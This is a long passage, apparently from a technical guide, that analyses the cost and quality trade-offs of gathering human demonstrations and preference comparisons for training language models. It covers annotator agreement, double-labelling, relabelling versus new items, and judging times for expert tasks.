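Annotators often disagree in other datasets too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and found diverging preferences in about 39% of them. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset with three to five annotators per pair. One person may want a detailed answer and another a short one. Adjudication can't determine which of them is right, but the developer can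 write clearer instructions about which kind of answer it wants.

The choice of annotators also matters. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test on 209 pairs in which trained, highly educated staff matched GPT-4's judgements 64% of the time, while people hired from the general public matched them 44% of the time. The gap is too large to be chance, but GPT-4's judgements can be wrong, so the test doesn't establish how accurate either group was.

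### Checking demonstrations

The table of overlap shares understates the cost of demonstrations, because it includes the cost of checking comparisons but assumes that every demonstration is good. Demonstrations contain mistakes too, but a second writer can't reveal them the way a second judge can, because two people almost never write the same summary. Teams therefore usually ask a reviewer to read the text and decide whether it is good enough.

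Suppose reviewing a summary takes as long as a comparison and costs 51 cents. The reviewer reads the post and one summary instead of two, but has to check that summary more carefully. Suppose also that the reviewer rejects one summary in ten and the team replaces it. A fully reviewed demonstration then costs ($1.63 + $0.51)/0.9, or $2.38.

| Demonstrations reviewed | Comparisons double-labelled | One demonstration | One comparison | Cost ratio |
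|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1.63 | $0.51 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 10% | $1.70 | $0.59 | 2.9 |
| None | All | $1.63 | $1.30 | 1.25 |
| All | All | $2.38 | $1.30 | 1.8 |
| All | 10% | $2.38 | $0.59 | 4.0 |

Checking everything reduces the ratio from 3.2 to 1.8. A team that reviews every demonstration but checks only a sample of its comparisons has a ratio of 4.0, higher than if it had checked nothing. This policy, in the last row, may be reasonable, since SFT trains the model to reproduce every word of a bad demonstration, while one bad comparison among thousands does less harm.

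A review is a weaker check than an independent judgement, because the reviewer sees the finished work first. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites a 1993 experiment in which people labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. They agreed on 92.8% of words when they started from nothing and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) reports that annotators worked faster and agreed more when they corrected a program's analysis of sentences, with about the same accuracy. The higher agreement came partly from the shared starting point, so a team should not compare a reviewer's approval rate with an agreement rate.

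If two reviewers rate the same texts, the team can measure how consistent the reviews are. Such ratings are often noisy. Two of Baumann and colleagues' annotators scored the success of 90 coding sessions from 0 to 100. Their rankings were quite similar (a correlation of 0.76), but their agreement was only 0.50 on a measure that also counts differences in the scores themselves. A decision to accept or reject avoids some of this difficulty and is enough for the budget.

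The reviewers' standards can matter more than the size of the sample. The creators of TACRED, a dataset about relationships between people and organisations, estimated from 300 items that 6.7% were wrong. Researchers who later checked every item put the figure at 23.9%. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* uses this case to argue for larger samples, but 300 items give a margin of error of only about 3 points, so either the two groups judged the items differently or the sample wasn't random.

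### Cheaper checks

A team often only needs to know whether a batch is acceptable, which takes fewer reviews than estimating its error rate. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, borrow a method from factory inspection. The team sets an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, and a reviewer checks items one at a time until there is enough evidence to accept or reject the batch. In a simulation on a dataset with mistakes in 6.4% of sentences, with the limits set at 1% and 3%, the reviewer needed to check 92 sentences on average. Estimating the error rate to within one point would have taken at least 803. The saving is smaller when the true error rate lies between the two limits, and across their analysis the method cut inspections by up to half.

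A reviewer can judge each demonstration acceptable or not, but comparisons need an answer key first. A researcher can choose pairs with a clear winner and mix them in with the ordinary work. With 20 such pairs and a pass mark of 16, more than 99% of annotators who click at random will fail, and more than 99% of those who are right 95% of the time will pass. The test costs about $10 per annotator, plus the researcher's time, and the team can reuse the pairs for every new recruit. But it only catches carelessness, because the pairs must be easy enough to have an undisputed answer.

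Beginners need more checking than experienced annotators. James reports that their judgements usually vary more and become more consistent with feedback and practice. Suppose ten people make the 20,000 comparisons. The team could double-label each person's first 100 and a random 2% of the rest. That comes to 1,380 items and would cost about $1,090, compared with $1,580 for a 10% overlap throughout. Of these 1,380 items, only the 380 chosen at random give a fair estimate of the overall agreement rate, with a margin of 4 to 5 percentage points.

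Double-labelling also helps to find unclear instructions before the main work starts. Ke and colleagues had all ten of their annotators label about 50 items from each dataset, answered their questions and revised the guidelines. At the Reddit speeds, having ten people label 50 comparisons each would cost $256. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that annotators' standards can drift over time and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits, so the team should spread its randomly chosen double-labelled items across the whole project.

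For the team with $60,000, a sensible set of checks might look like this.

| Check | Judgements or reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 comparisons judged by all ten annotators before the start | 500 | $260 |
| 20 comparisons with known answers for each annotator | 200 | $100 |
| Random double-labelling across both rounds, with adjudication | 841, plus about 227 adjudications | $660 |
| Reviews of demonstrations | 500 | $260 |
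| Total | | $1,280 |

These checks take about 2% of the budget, not counting the researchers' own time or the cost of replacing rejected demonstrations. Double-labelling all 20,000 comparisons would add $15,800 to the $10,260 the team paid for them.

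## Whether to buy a second label or a new item

Extra labels on the same pair measure agreement, and they can also make the training data more accurate, because a majority of three people is usually right more often than one person. But the same money could buy judgements on new pairs. The team with $60,000 still has more than $40,000 after its two rounds of comparisons and its checks, and has to decide which to buy.

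Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the cost of a new item as $C_U + C_L$, where $C_U$ is the cost of obtaining the unlabelled item and $C_L$ is the cost of one label. Another label on an old item costs only $C_L$. For a comparison, $C_U$ covers finding or writing the prompt and generating the two responses. When the responses are summaries of Reddit posts, $C_U$ is close to zero because the posts already exist and the summaries cost almost nothing to generate.

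### What a label is worth

Suppose each annotator picks the better response 84% of the time, the highest accuracy that fits the 73% agreement in the last section. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.593 + 0.339 \approx 0.93$$

Whether the rise from 84% to 93% is worth the price depends on how much wrong labels hurt training. A useful approximation is that a label is worth $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that it is correct. If a vote for the better response counts as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1, the average vote is $2p-1$, and the number of votes needed to distinguish that average from zero grows roughly as $1/(2p-1)^2$. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) uses a bound from learning theory in which the number of training examples grows in the same way, apart from a logarithmic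 factor.

On this scale, a perfect label is worth 1, a coin toss is worth 0 and a label that is 84% accurate is worth 0.46. Three new pairs with one label each are therefore worth 1.39, while one pair with the majority vote of three labels is worth 0.74. For the same number of labels, the new pairs are worth about 1.9 times as much.

The answer can change if items cost money. Let $u = C_U/C_L$ be the cost of an item measured in labels, and let $v_1$ and $v_3$ be the values of a single label and a majority of three. Three labels per pair are the better buy when

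$$\frac{v_3}{u+3} > \frac{v_1}{u+1}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad u > \frac{3v_1 - v_3}{v_3 - v_1} \approx 2.3$$

Relabelling is worthwhile once creating an item costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a label. If the team asks for the third label only when the first two disagree, it needs 2.27 labels per pair on average, and the break-even falls to 1.1. The next table gives both figures for other levels of accuracy.

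| Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of a majority of three | Break-even item cost, always three labels | Break-even item cost, third label only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 0.7 labels | 0.2 labels |
| 70% | 78% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 84% | 93% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 97% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 99% | 9.0 | 4.5 |

These numbers are rough. If we measure a label's value in bits of information, as in the earlier formula, the break-even at 84% is 1.7 labels instead of 2.3. Both calculations assume that each new pair is as useful as the last, which becomes less true as the dataset grows.

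They also assume that all pairs are equally hard. If some pairs instead have an obvious winner and annotators guess on the rest, extra votes don't improve accuracy, because the easy labels are already right and a majority of guesses is no more accurate than a single guess. A majority vote would then never be worth buying, however expensive the items were.

Annotators also differ in skill. If three annotators are right 74%, 84% and 94% of the time, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time, which is no better than the best annotator alone. A team that can identify its best annotator would do better to give her more of the work.

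### When the approximation fails

This rule always favors new items if they are free, but Sheng and colleagues found an exception. They took 12 existing datasets, changed some of the labels to imitate unreliable annotators, and trained decision trees, which classify an item by checking its features one at a time. In a dataset about mushrooms, with 60% accurate labels and 100 initial items, buying more labels for those items was better than labeling new ones. With 80% accurate labels and 50 initial items, labeling new items was better. When an item cost as much as three labels and the labels were 60% accurate, taking the majority of five labels per item worked better than single labels on 11 datasets and equally well on the other.

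Lin and colleagues explain why a second label can be more useful than a new item, even when new items are free. Suppose a model is learning to identify senior citizens by age. If it can only choose a single cut-off age, a few wrong labels hardly change the cut-off. If it can divide the ages into any number of ranges, it may create a range for every mistake. A flexible model is therefore more likely to benefit from relabelling. With a simple linear model and labels that were only 55% accurate, relabelling worked better than labelling new items on 5 of their 12 datasets, the five with 100 or more features.

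Labelling new items worked better with larger budgets. In a simulation that trained decision trees on 75% accurate labels, relabelling was better at first, but labelling each item once became better at around 60,000 labels. With 55% accurate labels, this happened at around 4,000. Once there are enough examples, the model can learn the pattern despite the mistakes.

A reward model is hard to place in this scheme. It has enough parameters to memorise thousands of wrong labels, but it starts from a language model that has already learned a good deal about text, and developers can stop training before it memorises much. The 12 datasets were small and their labels had simulated mistakes, so the budgets at which the best strategy changed shouldn't be applied directly to preference data.

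### Two thresholds for annotator quality

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, make a stronger case for labelling each item once. Extra labels can reveal which annotators are careless, but their method identifies those annotators from one label per item.

1. Train a model on all the labels, mistakes included.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the model's predictions. Someone who chooses at random will disagree with the model more often than someone careful.
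3. Train the model again, giving less weight to labels from unreliable annotators.

In their theory, labelling each item once is best when annotators are at least 82.5% accurate, assuming two-way choices, equally skilled annotators and enough labels in total. In their experiments, it also worked best at much lower accuracy. In one, only a fifth of the simulated annotators knew the answers and the rest chose at random among ten types of image, so about 28% of labels were correct. One label per image still gave the best result for a fixed number of labels. The same was true with real annotations from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which people marked the objects.

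The result depends on the training method. When Khetan and colleagues estimated annotators' skill only from agreement among the annotators, as older methods do, the model did better with five labels per image than with one. They also assume that unlabelled items are free.

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, call relabelling vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong, and note that this is contrary to Lin and colleagues' findings. Their method scores every item, labelled or not, by how much another label would probably help, and buys labels for the highest-scoring items. In a test with simulated annotators, it did at least as well as labelling only new items at every level of noise.

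However, Goh and Mueller's version without relabelling also used a different rule for choosing new items, picking those the model was least sure about. A wrong label on such an item can do unusual damage. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, found that with moderately noisy labels, choosing the most informative items did worse than choosing at random. Using 20% of a fixed labelling budget to relabel randomly chosen items clearly helped the model trained on informative items but had very little effect on the one trained on random items. Relabelling may therefore have seemed vital in Goh and Mueller's test partly because it repaired the damage from their selection rule. The test also used a single small dataset of sensor readings from a robot.

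The team can't tell whether its labelling accuracy is above or below these thresholds, because both 80% and 82.5% are within the range of accuracy that fits 73% agreement. This matters little for randomly chosen Reddit posts, because the approximation favours new pairs at every accuracy, and 20,000 labels is already a fairly large budget.

A second label on each of the 20,000 existing pairs would cost about $10,260. At 84% accuracy, the two labels would disagree on 27% of pairs and cancel out. On the other pairs they would agree, and the label they agree on would be right 96% of the time. By the approximation, the second labels would be worth about as much as 7,400 new pairs, while the same money would buy 20,000 new pairs.

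If the team does relabel, it should choose the pairs carefully. Sheng and colleagues compared spreading extra labels evenly with buying them for items where both the existing labels and a set of trained models were uncertain. With 60% accurate labels, average accuracy across the 12 datasets was 73.7% with an even spread and 79.5% with selection. Selecting items only by annotator disagreement didn't work well, because items with matching wrong labels never got another label. At 60% accuracy, three matching labels are right only 77% of the time. *Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) presents other ways to choose between labeling a new item and relabeling an old one, though Goh and Mueller found one of them too slow to run on images.

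### Prompts that experts write

Many developers now pay experts to write prompts, so their items are no longer free. The table applies the break-even at 84% accuracy to a few cases, at $30 an hour for a generalist and $100 an hour for a lawyer. The lawyer's times are invented.

| Source of the prompt | Judge | Cost of an item in labels | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing Reddit post | Generalist, about 1 minute | 0 | New pairs |
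| A generalist, 1 minute | Generalist, about 1 minute | 1.0 | Nearly equal, if the third label follows only a disagreement |
| A lawyer, 10 minutes | Lawyer, 5 minutes | 2.0 | Two labels, and a third after a disagreement |
| A lawyer, 10 minutes | Generalist, about 1 minute | 33 | Three or more labels |

An expensive prompt doesn't by itself justify relabelling, because an expert who charges a lot to write prompts also charges a lot to judge responses. In the last row, three labels per pair give about 50% more value per dollar than one. This assumes that the generalist judges legal answers correctly 84% of the time, which is doubtful.

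The table assumes that every new pair needs a new prompt, but the team can also have the model write two more responses to an existing prompt. Such a pair costs little more than a label, even if a lawyer spent all morning writing the prompt. Three different pairs from one prompt, each judged once, are worth up to 1.39, against 0.74 for three labels on the same pair. The true figure for the three pairs is lower because they share a subject and probably some of the same mistakes, but this overlap would have to reduce their value by 46% for relabelling to do as well. Judges also save time if they read the prompt once for all three pairs, as Wu and colleagues' labellers did with passages from novels.

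Relabelling makes more sense when the responses are expensive to produce, for example because an AI agent worked for hours on each one. It can also be better when the model's responses to a prompt are so similar that another pair would have no clear winner.

A team could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt, and its theoretical analysis favours mixing prompts. This would let a team pair a strong answer with a weak one even if the model's answers to each prompt are similar in quality. However, the judge would have to read two prompts, and the data would suit only a separate reward model, because DPO needs both responses to answer the same prompt so that $Z(x)$ cancels.

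### Preference datasets with several judges

Some public datasets, including HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, contain several judgements on each pair. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) reports that MultiPref used 227 annotators with different levels of expertise, who worked on 5,323 prompts. They also recorded whether each preference was clear or slight, which response was more helpful, truthful and harmless, and why. At 51 cents per judgement, MultiPref's four judgements on each of about 10,000 pairs would cost about $20,500, compared with $5,100 for one judgement per pair. The additional questions would raise both figures.

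Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether agreement among the four annotators could improve a reward model. Reward models are usually trained only on which response won. They ranked pairs by how strongly the annotators agreed, then trained the model to give the two responses a larger difference in reward when agreement was stronger. On RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, the resulting model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than one trained the usual way. The new method also matched the final score of the usual training with about 30% fewer pairs.

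This is good evidence that the extra judgements contain something useful, but it doesn't show that they are worth buying. Every pair in the dataset already had four judgements, and the researchers didn't compare them with four times as many pairs judged once. If pairs are free, four judgements per pair have to reduce the number of pairs by 75% to break even. With a reduction of 30%, they break even only if an item costs as much as six labels:

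$$0.7\,(u+4) = u+1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 6$$

This calculation assumes that ordinary training would score as well with one judgement per pair. If it would score worse, the break-even is lower. A direct test would train one reward model on repeated judgements and another on the same number of judgements on new pairs. Nobody appears to have published such a test on either MultiPref or HelpSteer2.

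Asking one person how strong her preference is would be cheaper than asking four people to choose. Kaufmann and colleagues tried this with the "clear" and "slight" labels, but the gain was only 0.6 points and could have been due to chance. Annotators' response times didn't help either, possibly because they were also filling in the other questions.

### When disagreement is a difference of taste

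When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, a second label gives information about those differences, and a majority vote discards it. The analysis so far has instead counted minority votes as mistakes. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model can also describe differences in taste. Each annotator can have a fixed opinion, with the randomness in the formula coming from which annotator gets the pair. Under this reading, a 75% chance of winning means that three quarters of people prefer that response.

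Suppose three of four people prefer a detailed answer to a short one. If the team keeps all four votes, the best-fitting reward for the detailed answer is $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points, higher than for the short one. If the team keeps only the majority's choice, the data look unanimous, and training keeps pushing the two rewards apart.

Sheng and colleagues tested a similar choice between keeping all the votes and taking the majority. Keeping them all helped when labels were 60% accurate, but not at 80%. Similarly, under the earlier approximation, keeping all three votes instead of only the majority's choice raises the value of a pair by 27% at 60% accuracy but by only 3% at 84%. These figures count all disagreement as error, so they leave out the value of knowing that people want different things.

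A model can learn an average preference without repeated labels. If 100 people each judge a different one of 100 similar pairs and 75 choose the detailed answer, the data show much the same split as four votes on each of 25 pairs would. An ordinary reward model gives each response one score for everyone, so differences in taste are a stronger reason to use many annotators and avoid majority votes than to buy second labels.

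Single labels can't show which particular pairs people disagree on, so a developer needs several labels per pair to find those disagreements and decide how the model should handle them. To adapt a model to different groups of users, the developer also needs to know who gave each label and to have enough labels from each group. Khetan and colleagues' method could do harm in that case, because it might treat an annotator with unusual taste as careless and give her labels less weight.

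The strength of a preference also matters when a model has to choose between actions with different risks. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The right choice depends on how much people prefer the good outcome to the mediocre one, so knowing only that they prefer it isn't enough.

Test data need repeated labels even if all disagreement between annotators is error. Suppose a reward model picks the better response 80% of the time. It would appear to be right only 70% of the time on a test set with single labels that are 84% accurate, because many of the labels it contradicts are wrong. If each test label were the majority of five judgements, the labels would be about 97% accurate and the measured score would be 78%. The team could buy five judgements on each of 500 test pairs for about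 $1,280 and still judge every training pair only once.

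## When judging takes as long as writing

Five judgements on each of 500 test pairs cost $1,280 because each judgement takes about a minute. If each took ten minutes, they would cost $12,500. For some professional work, a judgement takes nearly two hours.

### The inequality

In the notation of the cost formulas, a comparison is quicker to collect than a demonstration when

$$\frac{t_{\text{read}}}{k} + t_{\text{judge}} < t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{write}} + t_{\text{check}}$$

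If each reading of the prompt serves one comparison and nobody reviews the demonstrations, reading time cancels and judging only has to be quicker than writing. Both of those have parts of their own:

$$2\left(\frac{L_m}{R} + t_{\text{verify}}\right) + t_{\text{decide}} < t_{\text{research}} + \frac{L_h}{W}$$

$L_m$ is the number of words in each of the model's responses, and $L_h$ is the number a person would write. $R$ is reading speed and $W$ is writing speed. The judge spends $t_{\text{verify}}$ checking each response and $t_{\text{decide}}$ choosing between them, while the writer spends $t_{\text{research}}$ working out what to say.

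If people read 240 words a minute and write 20 (both speeds are assumed), reading two 120-word responses takes one minute and writing one takes six. At these speeds, if nothing needs checking and the choice is easy, judging takes longer than writing only when each of the model's responses is more than six times as long as the person's would be. For example, reading two 600-word responses takes five minutes, while writing an 80-word answer to the same question takes four.

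More often, judging takes as long as writing because a judge may have to verify two answers, while a writer researches only one. A judge who works out the answer herself does the same research as the writer. Research then adds the same time to both tasks, as reading did, and the only difference left is between reading two responses and choosing one, and typing a response.

### A book to read first

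A long source text brings the times for writing and judging close together, but it can't make judging slower than writing. In the extreme case, Wu and colleagues' labellers took over 12 hours to read each novel. At the times used earlier for whole books, the team could write about 154 summaries or make about 163 single comparisons in its 2,000 hours. Wu and colleagues estimated that the labour behind 100,000 of their short tasks would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

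Judging takes less time per summary when a labeller judges many summaries after one reading, as in their final test of the models. Two labellers read each of 40 recent books, each wrote a summary, and then they rated summaries by the models and by the other labeller. The test covered two model sizes and three kinds of training, with three summaries from each combination, which gave at least 18 model summaries per book. If one reading serves 18 comparisons at an assumed 15 minutes each, a book takes 16.5 hours in total, or 55 minutes per comparison, and the cost ratio is about 14 instead of 1.06.

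The 2,000 hours would then yield about 2,180 comparisons, but these would cover only 121 books, and judgements about the same book provide some of the same information. A team that needs summaries anyway can ask each writer for some comparisons afterwards, since she has already read the book.

### Facts that somebody has to check

Nakano and colleagues report that in *WebGPT*, a demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10. That ratio of 1.5 is less than half the ratio for Reddit posts. Writers searched the web through a text-only browser, quoted passages from the pages they found and wrote a paragraph-length answer that cited them. Judges saw a question and two such answers written by models, each with its quoted passages. In the full procedure, they rated how far they trusted the sources, marked how well each claim was supported, scored the answers on several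 qualities and finally said which was more useful.

Making only the final choice may take less than ten minutes. For most of the project, the researchers required the full procedure only 10% of the time and otherwise made everything except the final choice optional, but they don't report how long each version took. They trained the reward model on the final choice alone, and adding some of the other markings did not make the model significantly more accurate.

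In another way, ten minutes is too low a figure, because judges did not have to research anything. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues did not require independent fact-checking because they thought it was too difficult and subjective. If fact-checking had added more than five minutes, judging would have taken longer than writing. In one test against answers from Reddit, they removed the references and told new contractors to look up any claim that wasn't obvious, but they don't report how long that took.

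Comparisons were still useful even though writing a demonstration took only 1.5 times as long as making a comparison. At the average speeds, the 6,209 demonstrations took about 1,550 hours and the 21,548 comparisons about 3,590. The best model used both kinds of data. People preferred its answers to those of the version trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, and to those of the human writers 56% of the time. Part of that gain came from extra computing, since the model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. Nobody tested using the 3,590 hours to collect more demonstrations instead.

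### Long responses of similar quality

Two responses from the same model are often about equally good, and each may be better in some respects. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators on such pairs. The annotators read a deliberately difficult question, a source document and two long answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Just choosing the better answer took 419 seconds, nearly seven times as long as choosing between summaries of a Reddit post. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators took less time, 333 to 365 seconds, to judge replies to short conversations and explain their reasoning aloud.

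The extra minutes did not produce unusual agreement. Corrected for chance, it was 0.47, about the same as in *WebGPT*.

Whether writing would have been faster than judging depends on the length of the answer. Annotators in the same study also marked the passages they liked or disliked, and these came to about 415 words per response. Unless many of the marked passages overlapped, the responses were several hundred words long. At 20 words a minute, writing 400 words takes 20 minutes, much longer than the judge's seven. But if two of those seven minutes were spent on the question and the source, a writer who also spent two minutes on them could have written a 100-word answer in the other five, and that might have been all the question needed.

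Close pairs also yield less reliable choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

Under the approximation used for relabelling, a label is worth $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the chance that it is correct. If a person's mistakes on the two occasions are independent, this equals $2A-1$, where $A$ is the share of choices that match. A clear preference is then worth 0.48 and a slight one 0.17, about a third as much, and a close pair probably takes longer to judge. These values are rough, because only ten people took part and a switch to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. The researchers tested their models only on the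 clear preferences. If a team likewise discards slight ones, each comparison it keeps costs more.

### Answers that take seconds to write

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" A writer works it out and types 408. A judge who sees the answers 398 and 408 has to work it out too, and also has to read both answers. The written answer is also more useful, since it is right even when both of the model's answers are wrong.

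Nobody appears to have timed this case directly. The closest figures for both jobs are the minimum times given earlier for natural language inference, a minute to write an example and 45 seconds to label one. If comparing two examples takes twice as long as labelling one, which is a guess, it takes 90 seconds, 30 seconds longer than writing one.

Other experiments have compared the time people take to choose between items with the time they take to rate one item, which shows how much time the second item adds. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to read and rate a caption, and were not significantly faster when they compared captions. The researchers attribute this to the reading, which roughly doubles in a comparison. For example, if a caption took 4 seconds to read, a 10-second rating would leave 6 seconds for the decision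 and a 10-second comparison would leave 2. The decision would take a third as long in the comparison, but the total time would be the same.

Comparing was much faster than rating for paintings, which have no text to read. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing took 10.7 seconds per item and rating took 27.3. The saving in total time was smaller because each painting needed several comparisons. With ten comparisons per painting, which gave results comparable to those from ratings, the total time was only 21% lower.

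Short pieces of writing can also be quick even when they require some thought. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) had 64 annotators read feedback on stories, answer questions about it and write their own feedback, which averaged 56.5 characters, or about ten words. The whole task took a median of 82.3 seconds, only about 20 seconds more than the average comparison of two Reddit summaries. Some annotators wrote "n/a", which lowers both the length and the time. The two tasks are too different to give a ratio of writing time to judging time, but a team collecting numbers, labels or single sentences should time writing before assuming that judging is faster.

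### Professional work

The longest tasks give the strongest evidence in favour of judging. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected assignments from professionals in 44 occupations, with results such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. On the 220 tasks they published, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review it, a ratio of 3.7. At the median wage for each occupation, the work cost $361 and the review $86.

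The experts who supplied the tasks estimated how long the work took, and others in the same occupation checked and corrected the estimates. The paper's summary statistics give a higher mean for the same 220 tasks, 9.49 hours, which would raise the ratio to 5.2. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Software recorded the grading time of 109 minutes, which is the average for an expert's first grading of a task and so includes reading the request and any attached files. Later gradings of the same task were presumably faster.

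Graders also ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and wrote detailed justifications, which probably took longer than simply choosing between two. The ratio of 3.7 may therefore be too low for simple comparisons. It is less certain how well the graders checked the work. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, slightly less than the judges in *WebGPT*.

In work such as accounting, writing a response can take much longer than judging it. An accountant may spend a day finding figures and building a spreadsheet that another accountant can inspect in an hour. The formulas and sources shown in the finished file help the reviewer.

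A review costs less than producing the work, but still as much as 168 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The team's $60,000 would buy 166 pieces of work as demonstrations, about 700 reviews, or a mix of 388 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations and the rest reviews. For so few examples, the recommendation in the earlier table is SFT alone, unless the model already works as well as the experts.

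### When a model writes the first draft

All these writing times are for people who worked without a model's help. A writer can also ask a model for a draft and correct it, which shortens the writing time.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compares two expert versions of the *GDPval* tasks, one from people working alone and one from people using Claude models. The people using Claude took about 23% less time on average, including time spent writing prompts, waiting and correcting. Different people produced the two versions, and on some tasks those using Claude took longer.

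Other experiments have found widely different effects of AI on working time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an analysis of how much time AI saves, lists one by Noy and Zhang in which AI cut the time for writing tasks by 40%, and one by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI.

If writing a response takes $\rho$ times as long as judging one, and writers save a fraction $x$ of their time while judges save none, the ratio falls to $\rho(1-x)$. The two jobs take equally long when $x = 1 - 1/\rho$.

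| Task | Ratio without help | Writing 23% faster | Writing 40% faster | Saving that makes the times equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 69% |
| *WebGPT* answers | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 33% |
| *GDPval* tasks | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 73% |

The columns for faster writing use average time savings from other tasks, so they show only how sensitive each ratio is to writing speed. In the *WebGPT* case, a saving as large as Noy and Zhang found would make writing faster than judging.

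Lijo also gives a limit on such savings. If a task takes $H$ minutes without help, and a person with help spends $P$ minutes instructing the model, $L$ waiting and $V$ checking the draft, then

$$\text{speedup} \le \frac{H}{P+L+V}$$

Review time limits the speedup however good the draft is. The work takes an expert 404 minutes, reviewing a draft takes 109, and GPT-5 takes about 4.5 to produce one, so an expert who reviews every draft can be at most 3.6 times as fast as she would be without the model. Instant drafts would raise that limit only to 3.7. If she starts again whenever the draft is not better than her own work, which happened 61% of the time, she is only 1.1 times as fast.

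The inequality is simple arithmetic, but the figure of 3.6 depends on the 109 minutes graders spent on two or more pieces of work. If checking a single draft took 55 minutes, the limit would be 6.8.

By the same reasoning, judging time limits how much a team saves by moving from writing to judging. If a team replaces three quarters of its demonstrations with the same number of comparisons, the average time per example falls from 404 minutes to 183 on *GDPval* tasks, a factor of 2.2, but only from 15 minutes to 11.25 on *WebGPT* questions, a factor of 1.3. A better model does not change these factors unless its responses are also quicker to judge.

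Drafts create a more direct problem for comparisons, because a person correcting a draft checks one response and a judge checks two. Correcting is therefore faster whenever the corrections take less time than checking a second response and choosing between the two. If the ten minutes for a comparison in *WebGPT* were split evenly between the answers, corrections would have to take under five minutes. For *GDPval* tasks, where checking one draft takes 55 minutes, correcting would be faster only if the expert had to start again on fewer than about 12% of tasks. Experts would have had to start again far more often with GPT-5's drafts, but that model dates from 2025, and newer models probably need less correction.

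Better models should also make checking faster, though perhaps not by much. In Lijo's theory, a draft contains a serious error with probability $q$, and a person looking for one that is there takes $\kappa$ minutes on average to find it. The best time to spend checking is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}$$

where $q^\dagger$ is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the trouble. In his example, $\kappa$ is five minutes, fixing an error takes ten minutes and missing one costs ten hours later, which puts $q^\dagger$ at 0.85%. A person should then check for about 18 minutes if 30% of drafts contain errors, and for about 6 minutes if 3% do. A tenfold improvement in the model therefore saves less than 12 minutes. Lijo tested the theory only on AI reviewers, and in the test that varied the error rate nearly all of them checked either everything or nothing, so the formula remains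 a conjecture about people.

### Two judgements per comparison

At the speeds in *WebGPT*, a second judgement makes a comparison more expensive than a demonstration. The table shows how much data 2,000 hours would produce. The 27% disagreement rate also comes from *WebGPT*, the adjudicator again costs twice as much as an annotator, and the time to review a demonstration is an assumption.

| Item | Minutes of annotator time, or equivalent cost | Number for $60,000 |
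|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, unchecked | 15 | 8,000 |
| Demonstration, with a five-minute review | 20 | 6,000 |
| Comparison, judged once | 10 | 12,000 |
| Comparison, 10% double-labelled and adjudicated | 11.5 | 10,400 |
| Comparison, judged twice | 20 | 6,000 |
| Comparison, judged twice and adjudicated | 25.4 | 4,700 |

By the double-labelling formula, a comparison takes as long as an unchecked demonstration once the team double-labels about a third of the pairs and adjudicates the disagreements. This never happens for Reddit posts, because writing still takes 1.25 times as long as judging even when every pair is double-labelled. It doesn't happen for *GDPval* tasks either, where two reviews, plus adjudication in the 29% of cases where reviewers disagree, would take the equivalent of 281 minutes, compared with 404 minutes to do the task.

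If the team also reviews every demonstration, the two kinds of data take the same time, 20 minutes per example. The team then has to choose based on what the model would learn from each. Since new pairs usually improve training more than second labels do, the team would normally double-label only a sample and keep most of the time savings.

### Warning signs in a pilot

The timing pilot can reveal these problems before the team commits its budget. One sign is that judging time rises steeply with response length. The team can sort the pairs by combined length and compare the average times for the shorter and longer halves. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, another 100 words should add 25 seconds. If they add a minute, annotators are probably checking the text as well as reading it.

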